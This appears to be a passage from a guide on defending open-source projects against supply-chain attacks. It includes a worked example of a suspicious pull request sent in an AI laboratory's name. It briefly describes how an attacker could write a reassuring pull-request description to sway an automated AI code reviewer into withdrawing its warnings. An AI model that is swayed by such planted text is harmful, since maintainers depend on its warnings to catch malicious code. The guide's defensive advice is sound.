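Besides reading changes to build files closely, a project can limit the damage from a bad one. SLSA recommends giving each automated workflow only the permissions it needs and pinning the outside components it uses to exact hashes. After its attack, TanStack pinned its components this way, required logins that resist phishing, and added a scanner for unsafe workflows. Exact hashes would have protected projects from the tj-actions attack, which relied on moved version tags. However, somebody has to keep the hashes up to date. A bot can propose the updates, but the maintainer has to check that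 each proposal comes from the bot's account.

A project can hide names from an automated reviewer by first giving it only the changed code, though names in code comments would still get through. In a second run, the project can add the description and ask whether the code does what the contributor says. The maintainer should keep any warnings from the first run, even if the second run withdraws them, because an attacker would put a reassuring explanation in the description. Human reviewers can also read the code before they look at who wrote it.

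To confirm the sender, the maintainer should use contact details from the lab's own website, never those in the message. The maintainer should also ask whether a person has checked the finding, because Anthropic, for example, sends both checked and unchecked reports. A lab that sends thousands of reports should be able to answer from its records.

Waiting before installing new releases protects a project from its own dependencies. Automated scanners, like those that flagged TanStack's malicious versions, can still discover malware if everybody waits, because they don't need a victim to install the package. Urgent security fixes are a harder problem, because waiting leaves the project vulnerable, but an attacker can call any release urgent. A reasonable exception is to skip the wait only when a source independent of the release, such as a national vulnerability database, has confirmed the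 flaw it fixes.

### An urgent fix in a laboratory's name

Suppose a volunteer named Sam maintains the date library alone. Late on a Friday, a pull request arrives from an account with a leading AI laboratory's name in its username. The commit lists the laboratory's model as its author. According to the description, a single malformed date makes the library hang, so a stranger could use one to freeze a website. The sender asks Sam to publish the fix before Monday, when the laboratory will announce the flaw.

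The patch changes six lines of the code that reads dates and adds a test. It also adds a new dependency and alters a build setting, which the description calls routine maintenance.

Sam could merge it in five minutes. Instead, Sam spends about two hours on these checks:

| Question | How Sam checks | What Sam finds |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the laboratory's account? | Compares it with the accounts listed on the laboratory's website | It isn't listed |
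| Did the laboratory's agent sign the commit? | Opens the signature details | There is no signature |
| Did the laboratory send the patch? | Writes to the security address on its website | No reply yet |
| Is the bug real? | Writes a short test from the description and runs it on the current version | The library hangs |
| Does the fix need the dependency and the build setting? | Reads the code without running it | No, the six lines are enough |

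The first three results make Sam suspicious but don't prove a forgery. An employee might have used a personal account, and many genuine commits have no signature. The public pull request is also odd, because laboratories usually report vulnerabilities privately so that attackers don't learn about them before they're fixed. Still, an inexperienced but honest person could make that mistake.

Sam can't tell whether a model wrote any of the patch, who asked for it, or whether the Monday deadline is real. Sam also doesn't know why the patch includes two unnecessary changes. They might be part of an attack, or an agent might have added them while tidying up.

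Sam can decide without these answers. The bug is real and now public, so it needs a quick fix, but the fix doesn't have to be this patch. Sam writes a new patch, using the six lines as a guide, and leaves out the dependency and the build setting. A maintainer whose project depends on the library reads the change on Saturday morning, and Sam publishes it that afternoon. The release notes credit the account that reported the bug and don't mention the laboratory.

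If the test hadn't made the library hang, Sam would have asked for a better demonstration and left the pull request open. The kernel's rules for AI-found bugs require contributors to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, supply a tested fix and state clearly anything they couldn't test, because maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". Sam could add the same requirements to the library's instructions, for people as well as agents.

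The laboratory may reply on Monday. If it confirms that it sent the patch, Sam will know whom to ask about the build setting, but will still need a good reason to accept that setting. If it denies sending the patch, Sam should report the account to GitHub and keep a copy of the pull request for investigators. The published fix can stay either way, because Sam tested the bug and had someone else read the code.

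This approach is slower, and with a larger fix the delay could be serious. Sam might not be able to rewrite 300 lines over a weekend. In that case, it would be safer to publish a warning with a temporary workaround, such as rejecting malformed dates before they reach the library, than to merge code that no trusted person has read.

### Defences against the four claims

A maintainer can check the four claims that people read into a label separately, and none of the checks requires trusting the label itself.

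| Claim | Best defence | What one volunteer can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model wrote it | A signature from the agent's official account, checked before the merge | Compare the account with the company's published list, or treat the author as unknown | Whether the agent used the model it names |
| This person asked for it | A protected login, a human sign-off and the service's record of the request | Ask the contributor to explain the change | Whether someone stole the account, and why they want the change |
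| Nobody has altered it | A signature on the commit and an attestation for the package | Compare the hash of the merged commit with the one reviewed | Whether it was harmful before anyone signed it |
| It is safe | Review by a second person, independent tests and a delay before users install it | Read build changes closely, write one new test and swap reviews with another project | Subtle faults that every reader and test missed |
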